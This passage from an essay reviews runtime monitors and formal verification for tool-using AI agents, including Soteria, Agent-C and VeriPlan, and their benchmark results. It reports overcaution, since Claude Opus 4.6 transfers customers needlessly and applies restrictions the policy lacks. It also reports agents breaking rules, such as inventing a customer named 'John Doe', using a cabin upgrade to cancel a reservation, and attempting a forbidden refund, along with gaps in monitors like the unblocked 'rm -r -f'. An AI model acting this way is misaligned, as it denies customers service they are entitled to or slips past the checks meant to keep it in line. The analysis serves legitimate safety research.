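To make the probes more sensitive, a program introduces a known error into the original theorem, such as swapping "for every" and "there is". A language model then writes probes that distinguish the original from the altered version. On more than 2,100 pairs, many with deliberate errors, the method detected 89.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the faithful statements. At the same false-alarm rate, a language model judge detected 63.3% of the errors, and comparison with a back-translation detected 58.9%. The probes found 93% of missing assumptions but only 66% of errors about the type of object involved.

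Probes can't settle what an ambiguous sentence means, because a language model writes them from its own reading of the sentence. If that reading is wrong, the expected answers are wrong too, and a formula with the same misreading will pass. Within its 30-second limit, the proof program also failed to find about 7% of the proofs that existed, which caused many of the false alarms.

The method also misses what Mohammad and Sheikh call convention drift. In their example, the theorem is that a structure-preserving map between groups is one-to-one if only the identity element maps to the identity. The formalisation replaced groups with monoids, whose elements needn't have inverses, and every probe still gave the expected answer. A separate comparison of the types detected the change.

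This error is more serious than the word "convention" suggests, because the theorem is false for monoids. For example, the map that sends each pair of non-negative integers to its sum sends only (0, 0) to 0, but it sends both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to 3. The formalisation therefore claimed more than the original, and the probes that should have exposed this didn't.

Testing statements that are already theorems creates a further difficulty. The researchers count a formalisation as faithful if it can be proved equivalent to an accepted version using the mathematical library. But any two theorems in the library can be proved equivalent, even a deep one and a trivial one, because both are true. The method can therefore tell some of them apart only because the proof program has limited time and tools. User instructions don't have this problem, because a rule such as "ask before deleting" is true of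 some runs and false of others.

### From finished texts to requests

Statutes and theorems are finished texts, and a translator's job is to preserve what they contain. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a different task, turning an informal and usually incomplete request into specifications that a program can check. For example, a user who asks to "remove duplicates" from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 may want 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 3, 4. A formula for either reading could survive the round trip, match its own description and pass probes written for that reading. Lahiri points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

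The version of the extreme value theorem that Mohammad and Sheikh accept as faithful requires the set to be non-empty, although the English sentence doesn't say so. A literal translation would be false, because a function has no maximum on an empty set. Mathematicians agree on that condition, but there is often no such agreement about what a person meant by "tidy up my inbox".

The pass rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would formalise a user's instructions correctly. The Texas rules came one at a time with a prepared vocabulary, whereas users change their minds halfway through a conversation and refer to things that no tool can detect, such as whether a client would mind a call. Most of the contracts and theorems also don't involve the order of actions, but many of an agent's constraints do. None of these methods checks the agent's plan, so an agent could have a perfect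 formula and still add a restriction of its own when it plans.

Two results seem likely to apply to agents too. First, an agent's plan, like the 182 Dafny contracts, can pass verification against a formula that doesn't match the request. Second, when a system such as U-Define translates each formal rule back into English for the user's approval, the model writing the translation should be given only the formula. A model that is also given the request is more likely to repeat it, which would hide a mistake in the formula.

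There is also some evidence that asking users about concrete cases works. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that asks users about inputs on which candidate programs behave differently. In a study with 15 professional developers, TiCoder raised the share of AI-written code that they evaluated correctly from 40% to 84%. An agent told "do not delete until I approve" could similarly ask whether one approval covers every later deletion.

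## Airline and retail agents whose plans are verified

An airline's rules for its agents apply to every customer, so they are worth formalising carefully once. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts from rules written as formulas and checks both the agent's plan and each of its actions against them. The airline and retail policies come from *τ²-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent uses software tools to look up and change records.

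### A cancellation plan with a missing check

A model drafts the formulas from the written policy and the descriptions of the tools. The researchers then go through the policy clause by clause, correct the formulas and add missing ones. Under one airline rule, the agent can't cancel a reservation if the passenger has already flown part of it. The formula is

∀c: Cancel. ∃c′: NoFlown. (c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.reservation = c.reservation ∧ c′.result = true),

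where ≺ means "happens before". For every cancellation, there must be an earlier check on the same reservation, and the check must have found no flown flights. This is a precedence constraint that also compares data. A plain (¬cancel) W check would let an agent check one reservation and cancel another.

When a customer asks to cancel reservation RES123, the model writes a plan in a small programming language. The plan can branch, depending on what the tools return. In He and colleagues' example, the first attempt has three steps:

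1. Look up the reservation.
2. Calculate how many hours ago the customer booked it.
3. If the answer is 24 or less, cancel the reservation. Otherwise, refuse.

The plan never checks whether any flights have already been flown. Before the agent calls any tool, Soteria translates the plan and the formulas into the verification language Dafny. The translation keeps a log of the tool calls on each path through the plan. On the path that cancels, the log contains a cancellation but no check, so Dafny rejects the plan. The planner then receives an error report that identifies the formula, and can retry up to eight times.

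The verifier also tests whether each call meets the tool's requirements and whether the plan can get stuck. For example, if one branch covered bookings under 24 hours old and the other covered bookings over 24 hours old, a booking made exactly 24 hours ago would match neither branch.

The verifier covers every branch, so it applies the satisfaction check to the whole plan, but like that check, it doesn't detect plans that are too strict. The policy gives four grounds for cancelling: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is for business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason. He and colleagues' appendix includes a longer version of the plan that handles three of these but omits flights the airline cancelled. They mark only the missing flown-flight check as an error. Once the planner adds that check, the plan violates no formula,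 because the formulas specify when the agent may cancel but not when it must. An agent following the verified plan would therefore refuse to cancel for a passenger whose flight the airline had cancelled.

### Checking each call before it runs

The agent that carries out the plan is also a language model, and it may not follow the plan. Soteria therefore has a runtime monitor, a program that examines each tool call before it takes effect. The monitor adds the proposed call to the record of earlier calls and evaluates the formulas on the updated record. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing check. The agent then makes the check and tries again, and the cancellation goes through.

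The agent sees the plan as a flow chart that shrinks as it makes progress, but it may take other steps if they don't violate any formula. He and colleagues also offer a strict mode that allows only the steps in the plan. Suppose a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another, but the plan omits the lookup. Strict mode would block the lookup even though it is harmless. The mode therefore adds an invented constraint whenever the plan leaves out a harmless step.

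A monitor suits rules that forbid an action until something else has happened. Of the 98 formulas that He and colleagues list, 80 have this form. Another 16 limit the details of a single call, for example by banning emails without a subject. The last two are response constraints, which require the agent to verify a file by reading it back after writing or editing it.

The monitor does not block the write, because the agent may still read the file afterwards. Soteria checks for outstanding duties when the task ends, but that can be too late. If an agent has to take a database offline for repairs and then bring it back, its operator would want to know in advance that every branch of the plan ends with the database online, including the branch in which the repair fails. Soteria's verifier checks the whole plan by testing the formulas at every point where the plan can end, so it would reject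 a plan with a branch that leaves the database offline.

### Which part removed the violations

He et al. tested four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline tasks, 114 retail tasks, and 43 from Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks involving files, documents and command lines. They compared Soteria with an unguarded agent and three other systems. NeMo Guardrails has a language model judge each action, while AgentSpec and Agent Behavioral Contracts check actions against written rules.

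With Soteria, no agent violated a formula in any task, so conformance was 100%. The highest conformance among the alternatives was 93%. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents completed without a violation. "Best other" is the highest score among the four alternatives.

| Model | Airline, best other | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best other | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best other | Toolathlon, Soteria |
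|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0 | 60.0 | 20.2 | 35.1 | 2.3 | 11.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 45.6 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 31.6 | 56.1 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0 | 88.0 | 46.5 | 90.4 | 11.6 | 18.6 |

To find out which part of the system was responsible, the researchers started with an unverified plan and added one component at a time, testing two models on the airline tasks. Each arrow points from the percentage of tasks completed to the percentage completed without a violation.

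| Version | GPT-5.4-mini, tasks | GPT-5.4-mini, violations | Gemini 3 Flash, tasks | Gemini 3 Flash, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 54 → 44 | 13 | 58 → 32 | 27 |
| With plan verification | 56 → 46 | 10 | 56 → 32 | 24 |
| With ready-made sub-plans too | 54 → 50 | 12 | 62 → 38 | 22 |
| With the monitor too | 60 → 60 | 0 | 62 → 62 | 0 |

The planner can combine sub-plans, which are verified procedures for common jobs such as cancellations. GPT-5.4-mini produced a verified plan in 65 of 68 attempts with sub-plans and in 38 of 60 without them. Only the monitor stopped agents from breaking rules. Without it, agents with verified plans still broke them, presumably because they departed from the plans.

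The monitor blocks calls using the same formulas that the researchers use to count violations, so a working monitor should produce zero violations, at least for the 96 formulas it can enforce before a call. The more informative result is that blocking calls didn't stop agents from finishing tasks. Gemini completed 62% of tasks both with and without the monitor, but with it, every completed task was free of violations. The agent seems to have usually made the missing check when the monitor prompted it to.

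The experiment doesn't settle what plan verification is worth. None of the airline formulas requires a later action, so the tasks couldn't show its main advantage over a monitor. He and colleagues also didn't test their monitor without a plan. AgentSpec comes closest, because the researchers translated their own formulas into its rule format. Over five runs of the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, Soteria averaged 50.8% success and AgentSpec 48.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. (Soteria had three planning retries in these runs instead of eight.)

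Plans appear to have helped Claude Opus 4.6 much more, because it was too cautious without Soteria. It made the necessary change in only 57% of the retail tasks that called for one, and it transferred the customer to a human in 23 tasks. In one case, it used 11 tool calls to collect everything it needed for an exchange and then transferred the customer anyway. The policy allows a transfer only when the agent can't handle the request, so Opus was applying a restriction that the policy didn't contain. With a plan that named the next action, it made the change in every task that called for one. No formula forbids a needless transfer, so the improvement appears in the success rate but not in the conformance figure.

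### Whether safety costs anything

He and colleagues conclude that agents need not trade safety for utility, and their airline and retail results support this. With each of the four models, Soteria completed at least as many of these tasks as any other system, even if violations are ignored. However, an airline task with Opus cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without, because the planner writes a new plan after each message from the customer.

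The Toolathlon results support it less well. Without Soteria, Opus completed 13 tasks (30.2%), but only 5 (11.6%) without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 8 (18.6%), all without violations. Haiku showed the same pattern. It completed 7 tasks without Soteria, 2 of them without a violation, and 4 with Soteria.

Whether the five tasks that Opus lost are a real drawback depends on how much the rules matter. In one task, an unguarded Gemini agent looked up the results of some experiments and wrote the best one to a file. It made two tool calls and broke three rules, because it hadn't listed the folder, read the existing file or read back the new one. The user may still have received the right answer, but if the old file had contained other work, the agent could have destroyed it.

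Blocking without a plan did worse on Toolathlon. AgentSpec raised GPT-5.4-mini's conformance from 41.9% to 93.0%, but the share of tasks completed without a violation fell from 2.3% to zero. Conformance can rise when an agent gives up on tasks, because it then has fewer chances to break rules.

Dantas and colleagues' survey of 38 studies similarly concludes that blocking unsafe actions doesn't reliably lead agents to complete tasks safely. It describes runtime monitoring as the most mature way to enforce rules, but with guarantees that cover only single steps or short stretches of work. The conclusion about blocking rests on a single study, and the survey gives seven of its nine main claims the lowest of the standard certainty ratings.

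In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on the original version of the airline and retail benchmark. The same model planned, acted and judged its own actions. The judge caught as many as 94% of the rule-breaking calls, yet agents completed at most 5.3% of tasks safely with it and at most 2.6% without it. Blocking calls therefore didn't make safe completion rarer, but it mostly failed to help and used two to three times as much text.

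The agents rarely recovered from a block. GPT-OSS-20B completed the task after 8 of 25 safety rejections on the airline tasks and after none of the three on the retail tasks. Soteria's better results may come from stronger models, a monitor that reports the missing step, or both.

Most of the violations Sah and colleagues found involved made-up identifiers. In one conversation, a customer wouldn't share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The system accepted this, and the agent changed the order. Soteria's retail formulas require the agent to look up the customer before it changes anything, but as listed, they don't require the name to come from the customer.

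### Formulas compared with the policy

He and colleagues took a few hours to formalise each domain's rules, and they corrected and added formulas again while auditing their results. A conformance of 100% means that agents obeyed these formulas, which differ from the written policies in several ways.

| Written policy | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Get the customer's explicit "yes" before changing a record | None | Dropped |
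| Use the tools for changing or exchanging items once per order | None | Dropped |
| An insured passenger may cancel if the insurance covers the reason | An insured passenger may cancel | Weakened |
| Offer $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delay | Either amount is acceptable in both cases | Weakened |
| Don't cancel if the passenger has flown part of the trip | Don't cancel unless a particular tool has reported no flown flights | Strengthened |
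| Transfer the customer if the agent can't handle the request | After opening a customer's profile, look up a reservation before any transfer | Invented |

The most serious omission is the first, the rule that the agent must get a "yes" before changing a record, because an agent that never asked would still score 100%. This rule has the same form as "do not delete until I approve". The formulas can refer only to tool calls, and the customer's answer is part of the conversation. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar gap in the records of two agent-security benchmarks. Those records mostly lacked approvals and timestamps, so general rules about sequences could only flag risky types of action, which a list of keywords could have done equally well. A company could log each "yes" as an event, but a person or a model would still have to decide which replies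 count as approval.

The strengthened rule reasonably requires a tool call as evidence, because a monitor can't observe an agent working out from the reservation's flight dates that the passenger hasn't flown. But the rule affects the comparison with unguarded agents. They received the written policy, which doesn't mention the tool, so some of their violations may have been correct cancellations made without the required call.

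The invented rule usually makes the agent do one unnecessary lookup. The effect is worse for a new customer with no reservations, because the agent has nothing to look up and so can't properly transfer her to a human.

Some of the Toolathlon formulas are both too strict and too loose. To protect data files, one formula forbids any command that contains both the letters "rm", the name of the delete command, and an ending such as ".csv". It therefore also forbids `python format.py sales.csv`, because "format" contains "rm". Another formula bans `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, but permits `rm -r -f`, which does the same thing.

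In one case, the agent may not have done anything wrong. A customer wanted to cancel a reservation that didn't qualify, so an unguarded agent upgraded it to business class and then cancelled it. He et al. call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. But the policy lets passengers change cabin on any reservation if they haven't flown yet, and it lets business passengers cancel. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026), a paper about researchers mistaking unclear policies for agent errors, quotes both clauses. The benchmark gave the agent full marks, and none of the 24 airline formulas forbids the sequence. An airline would probably want to close the loophole, which would require changing the policy.

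### A refund to the wrong account

Two systems can report perfect conformance to the same policy and still enforce different rules. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which enforces rules during execution without a plan. Developers write the rules in a small language with terms such as Before and After. While the model is writing a tool call, a solver checks whether adding the call to the record of past calls would break the rules. If it would, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With open models, it can go back to the exact point where the call began, but with commercial models it has to request a new response.

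Agent-C can also query the company's database, so its rules can use facts that don't appear in the record of tool calls. In one of the benchmark's retail tasks, a customer who paid by credit card returns an order and demands the refund through PayPal. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its instructions and still tried to send the money to PayPal. Agent-C's rule compares the requested method with the one on the order, so it blocked the refund.

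Soteria's rule for the same clause only requires the payment method to come from the customer's profile or the order. The PayPal account is one of the customer's two registered methods, so an agent could make this refund with 100% conformance under Soteria, even though the refund would violate Agent-C's rule. Agent-C's rule has a smaller gap, because it accepts any payment method with "gift_card" in its name without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer.

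| Model | Conformance, unguarded → Agent-C | Tasks completed within the rules, unguarded → Agent-C |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4 → 100 | 71.8 → 75.2 |
| GPT-5 | 83.7 → 100 | 66.1 → 70.6 |

Kamath and colleagues call the last column "utility". It excludes tasks in which the agent broke a rule, so it could rise even if the agents completed fewer tasks overall.

Agent-C enforces rules that require a later action less well than rules that require an earlier one. For example, a rule can require the agent to close a file after opening it. If the model tries to finish with the file still open, the solver detects the violation and Agent-C ends the session with an error, which alerts the developer but leaves the file open.

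### Rules for a single request

Soteria's formulas cover the airline's requirements but not the passenger's. In one τ²-bench task, a customer wants two tickets for at most $500 in total. If they cost more, the agent should book only one. She will pay only with a single travel certificate. Booking both tickets for $550 would violate none of the formulas. The benchmark would catch the mistake because it compares the final records with a correct answer, but outside a benchmark there is no correct answer to compare against.

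Writing formulas for her booking request would take too long. He and colleagues spent "a few hours" writing theirs. If that means three hours, each formula took four to eight minutes, so three conditions would take someone who can read logic up to 24 minutes. An ordinary person could make the booking in less time. The effort might be worthwhile before an agent pays a company's wages or clears out a shared archive.

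However, many user rules recur. Experts could formalise "ask me before you pay" or "spend no more than this amount" once, test the formulas thoroughly, and let users fill in the details. The airline's procedures are also reusable, which justifies the effort of formalising them.

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of U-Define, takes a similar approach. GPT-4 matches each rule in a user's request to one of six types, such as fixed times or a required order, and fills in a linear temporal logic (LTL) template. As in U-Define, the user approves an English version of each rule before a model checker tests the plan. The planner gets up to three attempts.

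Twelve people used the system to plan a dinner, a week of appointments or the movement of patients through a hospital. When the researchers removed the step in which users check the rules, participants rated the system as significantly less useful and less satisfying. Five gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their rules and they couldn't correct it. The study collected opinions and didn't measure how many plans were correct, but these opinions suggest that people will inspect a short list of rules when they care about the outcome.

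An English list protects users only if it matches the formulas behind it. One of VeriPlan's examples is the rule that the cook may not cook the meatballs until the ingredients are mixed. The published formula is G((¬cook) U mix). The G applies the rule afresh at every step, so after mixing the ingredients, the cook has to mix them again before cooking, and then again. The formula allows cooking only at a step when mixing is also going on. Without the G, and with weak until, it would be correct. Another example, a dinner party at 6 p.m. on Wednesday, becomes a formula that a party on Thursday also satisfies. (GPT-4 translates each formula once more for the model checker, so the program may have tested something else.)

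A user would be unlikely to notice either error in the English version, because the components that write it have already seen the request. A sample plan would expose the first error, because a user planning a dinner would not approve a rule that rejects "mix the ingredients, then cook the meatballs".
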